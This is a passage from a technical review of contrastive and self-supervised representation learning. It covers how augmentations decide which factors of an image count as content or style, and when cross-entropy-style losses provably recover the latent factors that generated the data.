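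SimCLR fits this account only approximately because it does not square its similarities, so its loss is lower when negatives point in opposite directions than when they are perpendicular. However, many embeddings cannot all be opposite to one another, and Garrido and colleagues proved that with infinitely many negatives the similarities average zero, with a variance of one over the number of dimensions. With SimCLR's 128 dimensions, a typical negative similarity would be within about 0.09 of zero. They also trained a version of SimCLR that used the absolute value of each similarity, which scored 68.7% on ImageNet, compared with 68.6% for the ordinary version.

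They then changed VICReg into SimCLR one step at a time, training a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet at each step. VICReg scored 68.1%. Replacing the squares in its covariance term with a sum of exponentials, as in InfoNCE, gave 68.0%. Applying the variance and covariance terms to rows instead of columns made the loss contrastive and gave 67.9%. The last step, to SimCLR, mainly adds more negatives, but SimCLR with its original settings scored only 66.3%.

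The gap came from the set-up. With VICReg's projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a new learning rate, SimCLR reached 68.6%. Garrido and colleagues also corrected an error in popular SimCLR code that divided the gradients by the number of processors. Projector size mattered more than the choice of loss, since replacing a small projector with a large one raised VICReg's score by 3.5 to 4 points. After 1,000 passes through the training data, a version of SimCLR that normalised columns as VICReg does scored 72.6%, against 73.3% for VICReg. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the compute needed to tune such long runs.

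Better tuning also weakened the belief that non-contrastive losses need very large embeddings. With 256-dimensional embeddings, tuning raised VICReg's accuracy from the published 55.9% to 61.4%, and a larger projector raised it to 65.0%. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, but Garrido and colleagues also found that the features of the different methods correlated very strongly.

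### What the losses share and where they differ

All these self-supervised losses take their positive pairs from the same graph, and each has some way to prevent collapse to a single point.

| Loss | What pulls partners together | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Higher cosine similarity | Softmax over the other images |
| Spectral contrastive | Higher dot product | Squared dot products with other images |
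| VICReg | Smaller squared distance | Variance and covariance of the columns |
| Barlow Twins | Correlation between matching columns | Normalised columns and low correlation between different ones |

BYOL and SimSiam are exceptions, because their losses only pull partners together. They avoid collapse through the training procedure, where BYOL processes one of the two views with a slowly updated copy of the network and SimSiam passes no gradient back through one view.

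These losses differ in practice because they push embeddings apart in different ways. The spectral loss has no temperature and, unlike SimCLR's softmax, pushes on each negative in proportion to its dot product with the anchor. SimCLR's similarity matrix grows with the square of the batch size, while VICReg's covariance matrix grows with the square of the embedding dimension.

None of these choices changes which views are linked. If the augmentations can turn a red teapot into a blue one, every loss in the table pulls the two views together.

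## How augmentations decide which factors count as signal and which as noise

How closely these losses pull the red teapot and the blue one together depends on how often the augmentations turn one into the other. Colour is useless for finding a view's partner if the two views differ in colour half the time, but it is still a good clue if they differ a tenth of the time.

### The argument in premises

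1. SimCLR's loss is the cross-entropy for the question of which candidate is the anchor's partner.
2. The similarity that minimises this loss is the logarithm of p(y | x)/p(y), plus a term that depends only on the anchor.
3. The photographs and the augmentations fix p(y | x). Because the negatives are views of other photographs, they fix p(y) as well.
4. Therefore, for a given collection of photographs, the augmentations determine the best similarity, including which factors it responds to.

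The first premise is exact. The second holds if the negatives are independent and the network is flexible enough to produce any similarity. The third is true by construction. The conclusion applies to the minimum of the loss, which real networks may not reach.

The argument also works for each factor separately. Suppose that an image's factors are independent of one another and that the augmentation changes each one separately. The probabilities then multiply, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per factor:

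log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] = Σₖ log [ p(yₖ | xₖ) / p(yₖ) ]

where xₖ and yₖ are the values of factor k in the two views. If the augmentation replaces a factor with a random draw, whatever its value was, then p(yₖ | xₖ) equals p(yₖ) and the term is zero. The best similarity ignores that factor. If the factor never changes, its term is positive when the two views agree and minus infinity when they differ. Most factors lie somewhere between these extremes. Whether people care about a factor has no place in the formula.

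### A world of four images

Suppose there are four equally likely images: a red teapot, a blue teapot, a red bicycle and a blue bicycle. The augmentation never changes the shape but flips the colour with probability e. If the anchor is the red teapot, its partner is the red teapot with probability 1 − e and the blue teapot with probability e. Each image makes up a quarter of all views, so dividing these probabilities by 1/4 gives ratios of 4(1 − e) for the same image, 4e for the same shape in the other colour, and 0 for both bicycles.

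An instance classifier in this world has four classes and must name the original image from an augmented view. It can always recognise the shape, but a view that shows a red teapot comes from the blue teapot with probability e. Its loss is therefore at least −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e), the entropy of the original colour given the view. A classifier that ignores colour has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69.

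| e | Ratio for the same image | Ratio for the other colour | Lowest possible loss | Loss saved by using colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |

At e = 0.5, the red and blue teapots have the same ratio, so the optimum does not depend on colour. No network can achieve a loss below log 2, because each view is equally likely to have come from either teapot.

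At e = 0.1, colour still counts as signal. If both teapots are candidates, the red one is nine times as likely as the blue one to be the red teapot's partner, so their best scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the red and blue teapots then have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for two red ones. Their embeddings are close but distinct, so a probe could still read the colour from them.

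SimCLR alters both views, which increases the variation between them. If each view's colour flips 10% of the time, the colours of the two views differ in 18% of pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues believe this extra variation is why two altered views usually work better than one altered view paired with the original.

Information theory has a stricter notion of what two views share, which counts only what can be computed from either view alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* recounts how Gács and Körner studied this quantity in 1973 and showed that it can be far smaller than the mutual information, and is zero for most distributions of practical interest. In the four-image world, shape is always shared in this sense, but colour is shared only at e = 0. At e = 0.001, using colour still lowers the classifier's loss by 0.685 of a possible 0.693 nats. The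 contrastive loss follows this reduction, which changes gradually with e, so a factor can count as signal to a greater or lesser degree.

### Augmentations as equivalence classes

Treating factors as either shared or not shared gives a simpler theory. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022), Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues used augmentations to divide all inputs into equivalence classes, so that two views of the same input always belong to the same class. If the augmentation ever flips colours, the four-image world has two classes, teapots and bicycles. They then asked which representation would best serve every task whose labels never differ within a class. The class index holds exactly the information these tasks need.

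A representation is provably ideal for linear probes on all these tasks if and only if equivalent inputs have identical representations, a linear classifier can recover the class index, and the representations span at least C − 1 dimensions, where C is the number of classes.

Identical representations reduce the number of labels a probe needs. One labelled teapot settles the label of every teapot, so a probe can go wrong only on classes for which it has seen no example. With K classes and n labelled images, the worst-case expected error is

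(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

With five labelled images, the chance that a given class has no labelled example is 24% for four equally likely classes and 3% for two. Dubois and colleagues concluded that augmentations should be as strong as possible without changing the label. To test this, they trained four networks with augmentations at 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the standard strength, and the networks with stronger augmentations needed fewer labels. In a modified version of SimCLR, stronger augmentations raised linear-probe accuracy on TinyImageNet from 48.7% to 51.0%.

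Zaliaduonis and colleagues describe a similar recommendation, the InfoMin principle, which Tian and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this principle, two views should share as little information as possible while keeping what the task needs. A designer must know something about the task to follow either recommendation.

Dubois and colleagues also proved that ordinary cross-entropy training would produce an ideal representation if each equivalence class had its own label. The proof assumes equally common classes, vectors of length 1 and enough dimensions. Training with these labels lies between instance classification and supervised classification. In the four-image world at e = 0.5, an instance classifier cannot get below a loss of 0.69 because its labels separate images that the augmentation has made indistinguishable. A classifier with one label for teapots and another for bicycles does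 not have this lower limit. Nobody can list the equivalence classes of real photographs, so Dubois and colleagues interpret SimCLR and similar methods as approximations to cross-entropy with one label per class.

They concede that their theory is binary. A colour flip in one view out of a thousand merges the red and blue teapots as completely as a flip in half the views. Equivalence is also transitive. If a crop of white wall could come from either the dog's photograph or the house's, the two photographs belong to the same class, and enough such links would put almost all photographs into one class. The graph of HaoChen and colleagues avoids this by giving rare links little weight.

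### The content and style theorem

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a similar all-or-nothing result for continuous factors such as position and hue. They write an image as x = f(c, s), where c is the content factors and s is the style factors. They assume f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image has exactly one set of factors. They also assume the factors have a continuous density that is positive almost everywhere. The factors need not be independent. For example, the kind of object may influence its colour.

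The augmentation leaves every content factor unchanged and alters a random subset of the style factors. Each style factor must have some chance of changing, and when it does, it must be able to take any value close to its old one.

The encoder g outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the augmented copy and H is the entropy of the outputs. The first term is the alignment of Wang and Isola, and the second plays the role of uniformity, because the entropy is highest when the outputs fill the available space evenly.

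The theorem states that the output of any smooth encoder that minimises this loss is an invertible function of c, so it contains all the information about the content and none about the style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this block-identifiability, because the encoder recovers the content as a whole but may mix the individual factors within it.

The proof has three steps. First, an encoder can achieve the best possible value of both terms at once by computing c from the image and transforming it to be uniformly distributed. Both views share c, so the alignment term is zero, and no distribution on this range has higher entropy than the uniform one. Every minimiser must therefore be perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform. Second, if a minimiser's output depended on style for some images, the augmentation would sometimes change their style and the two outputs would differ. The alignment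 term would then be above zero, which contradicts the first step. Third, since the output depends only on c, the minimiser must map the distribution of c to a uniform one, and a smooth function can do this only if it is invertible.

Alignment and uniformity usually conflict, but an encoder can achieve both here because the content alone can fill the output space. The contrastive loss approaches a sum of an alignment term and a uniformity term as the number of negatives grows, so von Kügelgen and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of SimCLR's success. The kind of object counts as content because crops and colour distortion leave it unchanged.

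An encoder can keep a factor that is mostly noise if it has more outputs than the content needs. In the theorem, the content fills all the outputs, so the encoder discards style completely, including a colour that changes in 10% of pairs. In the four-image world, the best similarity at e = 0.1 uses that colour because the content leaves room for it. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more outputs than there were content factors, it used the spare ones for style, because this raises the entropy. With too few outputs, it learned a mixture of the content factors.

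### Testing the theorem

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style factors, mixed by a small neural network. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE, then tried to predict the factors from its output and measured R², the share of a factor's variation that the prediction explains. R² for content was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four versions of the experiment. R² for style was 0.07 when all the factors were independent and every style factor changed in every pair.

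When style depended on content, R² for style rose to 0.80. A representation of the content then predicts much of the style, even if the encoder has discarded style itself. In another run, the style factors were related to one another but not to the content, and R² for style was 0.37. Dependence on content cannot explain that result, so the representation must have retained some style information.

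They then trained a ResNet-18 on Causal3DIdent, their set of rendered images with seven kinds of object. They produced the views either by ordinary augmentation of the finished image or by changing chosen factors and rendering the scene again, which alters exactly those factors. The table gives the accuracy for the kind of object, where guessing would score about 0.14, and R² for the other factors.

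| Difference between the views | Kind of object | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hues changed before rendering | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Positions changed before rendering | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

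The results with re-rendered views largely matched the theorem's predictions. Changing the hues removed the background hue from the representation and kept the kind of object, and changing the positions removed the spotlight's position and kept the background hue. Some information about the object's hue remained even when that hue was changed, because in this dataset it depends on the other factors (the hares, for example, tend to match their surroundings) and a network can partly predict it from them.

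Ordinary augmentations also removed the expected factors, but one type of augmentation alone was not enough to preserve the kind of object. The background hue was the only factor in the table that the network learned from small crops. Two crops of the same image share their background colour, which is often enough to match them. Adding colour distortion made this clue useless, and the network then recognised every object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the combination isolates the kind of object as the only content, but their figures for the two positions, 0.69 and 0.93, don't fit this.

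Repeating the tests with Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR's loss gave mostly the same pattern, as we would expect if the augmentations matter more than the form of the loss. Photographs of objects on a robot arm showed a similar trend.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn against choosing augmentations carelessly in fields such as medical imaging, because the choice implicitly defines which factors count as content. They also caution that an augmentation may change more than its name suggests. For example, rotating a finished image changes the object's position as well as its orientation.

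### Factors that vary by different amounts

Real augmentations change different factors by different amounts. A tight crop may move an object a long way, a mild blur changes its sharpness a little, and neither changes what kind of object it is. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that all factors vary equally, and the content and style theorem assumes that some do not vary at all. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to the cases in between.

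Like Zimmermann and colleagues, they place the latent factors on a sphere and assume that all points are equally likely. The probability that a point z has the partner z⁺ is proportional to

exp( −Σₖ λₖ (z⁺ₖ − zₖ)² )

where λₖ is the concentration of factor k. A high concentration means that the factor hardly changes between views, so it resembles content. A low one means that it changes a lot, so it resembles style.

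Since all points are equally likely, the logarithm of the ratio is, up to a constant, minus the sum in this formula. The best similarity is therefore a squared distance in which every factor has its own weight. SimCLR's cosine similarity also amounts to a squared distance, but one that gives every output the same weight. Rusak and colleagues replaced it in the softmax with

−Σₖ λ̂ₖ (fₖ(x) − fₖ(y))²

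where fₖ(x) is the k-th output of the network and the weights λ̂ₖ are learned along with the network. They call the result AnInfoNCE, for anisotropic InfoNCE. It is still a cross-entropy loss over candidates.

They proved that a network which minimises this loss recovers the latent factors, except that it may rotate or reflect factors with equal concentrations among themselves. The learned weights equal the true concentrations, though possibly in a different order. In the proof, the formula for the best similarity implies that the weighted distance between any two outputs equals the weighted distance between the true latent points. Only a linear map can preserve all these distances, and it cannot mix factors that have different weights. If all the concentrations differ, the network recovers each factor separately, up to order and sign.

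The first tests used ten artificial factors, five with a concentration of 5 and five with a concentration that changed from test to test. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups over a wide range of concentrations, while ordinary InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the factors that varied more. Rusak and colleagues then generated images of handwritten digits from ten factors, with concentrations spread evenly from 5 to 50. A linear map from the network's outputs explained 99.7% of the variation in the factors after training with AnInfoNCE and 77.4% after training with InfoNCE.

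The theorem also covers negatives that resemble the anchor. If the negatives follow the same kind of distribution around the anchor as the positives do, with concentrations λₖ⁻, the best weight for factor k is λₖ − λₖ⁻. The closer the negatives are to the anchor in some factor, the less that factor counts. The speech experiment of van den Oord and colleagues, which drew its negatives from a single speaker, fits this pattern. What counts as signal therefore depends on both the augmentations and the rule for choosing negatives.

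### The trade-off on photographs

On photographs, AnInfoNCE kept more information but gave worse classification. The true factors behind CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are unknown, so Rusak and colleagues used a substitute measure, augmentation readout. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen features to detect whether an image had been converted to greyscale or had its brightness, contrast, hue or saturation changed. Guessing would score 50%. The encoders were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, both trained with SimCLR's augmentations. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the readout is the average over the five changes.

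| Data and loss | Classes, backbone | Readout, backbone | Readout, projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE without scaling to length 1 | 83.2 | 91.2 | 74.6 |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2 | 74.4 | 53.0 |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0 | 79.3 | 57.1 |

On CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE raised the readout by 22.8 points and lowered class accuracy by 2.5 points. On ImageNet, it raised the readout by 4.9 points and lowered class accuracy by 9.2 points. Most of the readout gain on ImageNet came from brightness and contrast, because greyscale detection was already almost perfect with either loss.

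Rusak and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from keeping brightness and contrast mainly to a mismatch between real augmentations and the distribution their theorem assumes, and they ran controlled tests to check this. If brightness and contrast do not help to recognise objects, discarding them would do no harm, but that does not explain why keeping them lowers accuracy.

In one experiment, the same network was trained twice on digit images, with only the source of the views changed. When the views came from the bell-shaped distribution that AnInfoNCE assumes, it recovered every factor perfectly and classification did not suffer. When the views came from SimCLR-style crops and blurs, AnInfoNCE recovered more than InfoNCE (R² of 0.44 against 0.34) but classified fewer digits correctly (94% against 97%). These augmented images did not follow the assumed bell curve, and for some factors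 their distribution had two peaks.

Rusak and colleagues compared InfoNCE with AnInfoNCE on Causal3DIdent. When they changed the factors before rendering, models trained with either loss classified every object correctly, and AnInfoNCE raised R² for the factors from 0.24 to 0.94. When they used ordinary augmentations instead, AnInfoNCE raised R² only from 0.51 to 0.65 and lowered class accuracy from 100% to 84%.

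The trade-off disappeared when Rusak and colleagues used a single kind of augmentation. With colour changes alone, AnInfoNCE raised class accuracy on Causal3DIdent from 90% to 98% and R² from 0.41 to 0.85. But training on photographs needs several augmentations at once. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 48.6% with colour changes alone. They suspect that one weight per factor is too simple to describe several augmentations acting together.

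These tests support their explanation for small, artificial images, but they do not rule out other causes on ImageNet. InfoNCE may do well on photographs partly because it discards style so thoroughly.

### Designing augmentations to separate content factors

Augmentations might also determine whether a network separates the factors it keeps. Rusak and colleagues trained one encoder with two sets of augmentations and separate weights for each set. Two factors can then stay mixed only if they have the same concentration as each other in both sets. With 20 artificial factors, R² was 0.48 for InfoNCE, 0.93 for AnInfoNCE and 0.98 for training with both sets. The researchers doubted, however, that anyone could design such sets for real images.

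*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) addresses the design problem for content factors. Suppose one network stores an object's horizontal and vertical position in two separate outputs, and another stores their sum and difference. Both contain the same information, so the content and style theorem does not distinguish between them. But in the second network, moving the object sideways changes both outputs.

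Smith solves this by letting the content vary a little. Each image has a fixed average position, and its views scatter around that average. The program also draws a strength s that controls how widely each image's views scatter, and records it for use in training.

Suppose that the horizontal and vertical positions scatter independently. If their variances are equal, their sum and difference are also uncorrelated, so there is no reason to prefer one description to the other. Now let the horizontal variance be exp(s) and the vertical variance exp(2s), where s varies between images. The covariance of the sum and the difference, after scaling both by 1/√2, is half the difference between the two variances. It is 0 for an image with s = 0 and about −2.3 for an image with s = 1. The original positions remain uncorrelated within every image, so a learner that looks for outputs with this property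 can reject the mixture.

In general, the logarithm of each factor's variance is a constant plus a slope times the strength. Smith calls the slopes variance fingerprints. If every factor has a different slope, a single strength variable is enough to identify each factor individually, up to order, scale and shift. Factors with equal slopes may stay mixed. The theorem assumes that the scatter is Gaussian, that different factors always give different images, and that the averages and strengths vary enough across images.

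The training loss is again a cross-entropy over individual images, based on the memory bank of Wu and colleagues. The score for each candidate image depends on how far the view lies from that image's stored average, relative to the variance that its recorded strength predicts. A second term pushes the measured variances towards the predicted ones and the correlations towards zero.

Smith tested the method on dSprites, a set of simple images of 2D shapes, with augmentations that shifted horizontal position, vertical position and size. The average correlation between each output and its matching factor was 0.84 when the strengths were the same for every image and 0.93 when they varied moderately. The R² of predictions from the whole representation hardly changed, at 0.88 and 0.85. Varying the strengths therefore affected how the network arranged the information much more than how much it kept.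 The network also learned which augmentation affected which output in all five runs.

With the widest range of strengths, the correlation fell to 0.58 and R² to 0.39. Smith points out that the shifts were also much larger in that test, so the result does not show which change caused the drop.

A second experiment used rendered scenes whose object, floor and wall each had a separate hue. Smith assigned two outputs to each hue and gave both the same fingerprint, so the theorem predicts each pair will capture one hue without separating its two outputs. On average, each pair predicted its own hue with an R² of 0.50 and the other hues no better than a constant guess. With equal strengths, R² for a pair's own hue was 0.14.

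Each of Smith's augmentations targeted a factor known in advance, and the experiments did not include natural photographs. A random crop of a photograph changes position, size, background and visible parts at once, so it is unclear how a designer would make each of them change in its own distinct way.

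## When cross-entropy training recovers the underlying factors

According to the content and style theorem, a network keeps the factors that augmentation leaves unchanged and discards the others. According to a rival account, a network that minimises the contrastive loss recovers all the latent factors, including those that differ between views. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call these the invariance and recovery explanations, and argue that the second is more complete. Both are supported by theorems about nearly the same loss, so the difference must lie in the theorems' assumptions.

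Training recovers the underlying factors if every network that minimises the loss outputs the true factors, up to a simple transformation, a property called identifiability. For example, if the factors are a teapot's position and size, a network that outputs their sum and difference has recovered them, because a linear probe can compute position and size from those outputs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes this from the guarantee that repeated training runs give the same representation up to a simple transformation. That guarantee can hold even when every run distorts the factors.

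### Unmixing signals with a classifier

The explanation of when training recovers the underlying factors comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for separating mixed signals. In the usual example, two people talk in a room and two microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. If the mixing only adds the voices in fixed proportions, and the voices are independent and not Gaussian, ICA can recover each voice, but not their order or original volume.

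The pixels of a photograph depend nonlinearly on factors such as a spotlight's position, so recovering those factors means undoing a nonlinear mixing function. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the proof that this is impossible in general, even with unlimited data. This is because two independent factors can each be transformed to have a standard Gaussian distribution, and rotating the transformed pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also Gaussian and independent. Both pairs explain the photographs equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the photographs alone which pair generated them.

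Extra information about each input can make the underlying factors recoverable. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, assumed that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable, such as the time of recording. The factors must be independent given this variable, and the variable must affect their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. They trained a classifier to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary value from pairs with shuffled auxiliary values. The classifier's score is a sum with one term for each output of the network. At the optimum, each output is an invertible function of a single factor.

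This is a form of contrastive learning, with true pairs as positives and shuffled pairs as negatives. The classifier's best score is the logarithm of p(u | x)/p(u), where x is the observation and u the auxiliary value. SimCLR's similarities fit the same ratio. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists two common choices for u, the time stamp and a second view of the same thing, the latter being SimCLR's choice.

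### Recovery up to rotation

Zimmermann and colleagues proved a recovery theorem for InfoNCE. It builds on their result that a flexible enough network makes the dot products between embeddings proportional to those between latent points, provided the latent points are spread evenly over a sphere and each point's partner follows a bell curve centered on it.

The remaining step is to show that such a network recovers the latent points. Suppose each point has three coordinates, and take three points, one on each coordinate axis. Their dot products with one another are zero, so their embeddings are also perpendicular and can serve as a new set of axes. Any other embedding's coordinates along these axes are its dot products with the three embeddings, which equal the latent point's coordinates up to a constant scale. The embeddings are therefore a copy of the latent points, possibly rotated or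 reflected.

The theorem assumes infinitely many negatives and a smooth encoder. If the embeddings have length 1, an exact match also requires the concentration of the bell curve to equal 1/τ, which is 10 when the temperature τ is 0.1.

The rotation stays undetermined because a bell curve looks the same in every direction. Zimmermann and colleagues also considered factors that fill a box instead of a sphere, and replaced the dot product in the loss with a distance. Suppose the probability of a partner falls with the sum of the absolute differences between factors. Two points that differ by 1 in a single factor are at distance 1, but a 45-degree rotation would make that distance 1.41. Because rotation changes the distances, the network must recover each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale.

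The theorem was tested on ten artificial factors mixed by an invertible neural network. A linear map from the raw observations explained 67.0% of the variation in the factors. After contrastive training under the theorem's assumptions, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.4%. It still explained at least 98% when the positive pairs came from a distribution with a different shape than the theorem assumes. Recovery failed when the latent points as a whole were more concentrated than the positive pairs, because the two views in a pair were then no more alike than unrelated views.

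The results were weaker for 250,000 rendered images of a coloured object under a spotlight, which also had ten known factors. A ResNet-18 recovered 96.7% of the variation when the assumptions held, but 65.7% when the factors filled a box and the embeddings lay on a sphere, as SimCLR's do. Also using SimCLR's augmentations to make the positive pairs lowered the figure to 45.5%, less than half of what the theorem promises under ideal conditions. About three fifths of the total drop came from the shape of the embedding space and the rest from the augmentations.

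Recovery does not depend on negatives. *DSReg* (2026) restates a theorem of Klindt and colleagues about LeJEPA, a method that pulls the embeddings of related observations together and requires all embeddings to follow a Gaussian distribution. The factors are independent Gaussians, and each factor's value in the second view is

z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. The minimisers of the loss recover the factors up to a rotation.

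### Predictable factors survive

This Gaussian model shows how the two accounts fit together. The network learns the factors rather than some complicated function of them because the factors are the easiest features to match between views. If a factor has a correlation of 0.9 between views, its square has a correlation of only 0.81, and so does the product of two such factors.

Suppose the augmentation changes some factors more than others, so that position has a correlation of 0.9 between views and colour 0.5. Suitable polynomials of position up to the sixth degree are then easier to match than colour, because even the sixth-degree one has a correlation of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. VICReg's loss requires only that outputs vary enough and are uncorrelated, so a flexible network with six outputs would minimise it by encoding position in six ways and ignoring colour. A seventh output would encode colour.

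How much a network lowers the contrastive loss by keeping a factor also depends on how well the factor's value in one view predicts its value in the other. With infinitely many negatives, a flexible enough network can use a factor to lower the loss by at most the mutual information between these two values. In the Gaussian model this is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them.

| Correlation of the factor between views | Largest reduction in the loss (nats) |
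|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 |
| 1 | unlimited |

The network therefore keeps a factor to the extent that the factor's value in one view predicts its value in the other, provided there are enough outputs to represent it. Zimmermann and colleagues assume that every factor is equally predictable and that there are enough outputs for all of them, so the network keeps them all. The content and style theorem assumes that the content is perfectly predictable and that there are only enough outputs for the content, so the network discards the style, even if the style in one view partly predicts the style in the other. AnInfoNCE handles the cases in between by giving each factor its own weight.

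### When some factors never change

The recovery theorem does not hold when augmentations leave some factors completely unchanged, as SimCLR's do. Zaliaduonis and colleagues state the requirement as a diversity condition. From any anchor, the augmentation must have a nonzero chance of reaching every region of the latent space that contains images. A bell-shaped distribution over the whole sphere meets this condition, but cropping and recolouring do not.

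To see what goes wrong, split each latent point into a fixed part, which both views share, and a varying part. Suppose that in some positive pair the fixed part contributes 0.5 to the similarity and the varying part contributes 0.4 out of a possible 0.5. A faithful copy of the latent points gives the pair a similarity of 0.90. If the network shrinks the varying part by 10% and rescales the embeddings to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.91.

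Shrinking also spreads the embeddings less evenly, which raises the other term of the loss. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that this increase has no first-order part, so a small enough shrinkage always lowers the total loss. A distorted map therefore gets a lower loss than any faithful one, and a more flexible encoder does not help.

They regard this shrinking as a failure, because distances between embeddings no longer match distances between latent points. But it is also the first step towards invariance, since the network gives less weight to the factors that the augmentation changes. The proof shows that some shrinking lowers the loss, but not that the network with the lowest loss removes those factors entirely.

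They then trained encoders on observations generated in five different ways from points on a sphere in three dimensions. To violate the condition, they held the first coordinate fixed within each positive pair. The table gives R² for a linear map from the encoder's output to the true coordinates.

| How the observations were made | Condition met | Condition violated | Violated, corrected loss | Violated, suited architecture |
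|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent points unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible neural network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Separate rotation of each patch | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The spiral result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If R² averages over the three coordinates, a network that reproduced only the fixed one would score about 0.33, and the other scores in the third column are lower than that. The networks apparently distorted even the coordinate they could match perfectly. This is consistent with the content and style theorem, which guarantees an invertible function of the content but not a linear one. A low linear R² therefore does not show that the information is gone.

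The corrected loss draws its negatives only from points that share the anchor's fixed part. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that faithful maps minimise this loss, though other maps minimise it too. The fixed part is unknown for real photographs, so they suggest using other augmented copies of the same image as negatives.

The suited architectures did much better, but Zaliaduonis and colleagues had designed each one to invert the process that generated its observations. This shows that an architecture can supply what the positive pairs leave out. It doesn't show how to design one for photographs, where the process is unknown.

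Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million weights. The ResNet had the best linear-probe accuracy and the fully connected network the worst, whichever augmentations they used. The gap widened when they removed cropping, which they took as a sign that architecture matters more when the augmentations vary less. However, the experiment does not favour either account, because the true factors of CIFAR-10 are unknown and the invariance account would also predict that more augmentations improve classification.

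### Recovery from instance labels and class labels

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues proved that classifiers with learned weight vectors can recover latent factors too. Their first theorem covers instance classification with DIET, and their second covers ordinary classification with human labels.

The theory assumes that the images form clusters. Each class has a centre on a sphere, with one point for dogs and another for bicycles. The latent point of a dog image comes from a bell curve around the dog centre, and different points give different images. There must be more classes than a latent point has coordinates, and the centres must not all lie in one plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions).

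For instance classification, the model also makes a less realistic assumption, that each view of a photograph is a fresh draw from the whole class. A view of one dog is then as likely to resemble any other dog as the dog it came from, so a classifier can identify the class but not the individual photograph. With ten photographs per class, its loss can't fall below log 10, or about 2.3. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real augmentations may not behave this way.

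Their proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. By Bayes' rule, when classes are equally common, the true probability of class c for a latent point z is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where v_c is the centre of the class and κ the concentration. The classifier's probability is proportional to exp(β w_c · h(z)), where w_c is its weight vector, h(z) the network's output and β an inverse temperature. Dividing the probabilities of two classes and taking logarithms gives

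β (w_dog − w_bicycle) · h(z) = κ (v_dog − v_bicycle) · z

Every pair of classes gives an equation like this. If the latent points have two coordinates, the dog, the bicycle and the teapot give two independent equations, which are enough to determine both coordinates. All the equations are linear, so h(z) must be a linear function of z. A linear probe can therefore recover every latent coordinate from the output, even though the network was trained only to predict classes.

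In DIET, two photographs of dogs share a centre, so the right-hand side of the same equation is zero for every z and their weight vectors must be equal. The outputs for the two photographs can still differ.

The theorems of Reizinger and colleagues apply to the layer below the final classifier, which people keep after training. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues applies to the output that the loss compares, which SimCLR users usually discard along with the projector.

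Reizinger and colleagues trace all these methods back to the ICA method of Hyvärinen and colleagues, which uses an auxiliary variable. If that variable is time, the result is time-contrastive learning. If it is the image's number and the factors follow the cluster model, the result is DIET. Replacing the image's number with its class gives supervised classification. These theorems recover only a linear mixture of the factors because the label moves the centre of the bell curve without changing its shape. If the auxiliary variable changes the distributions in more varied ways, as Hyvärinen and colleagues assume, each factor can be recovered separately.

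### How well the theorem holds up in experiments

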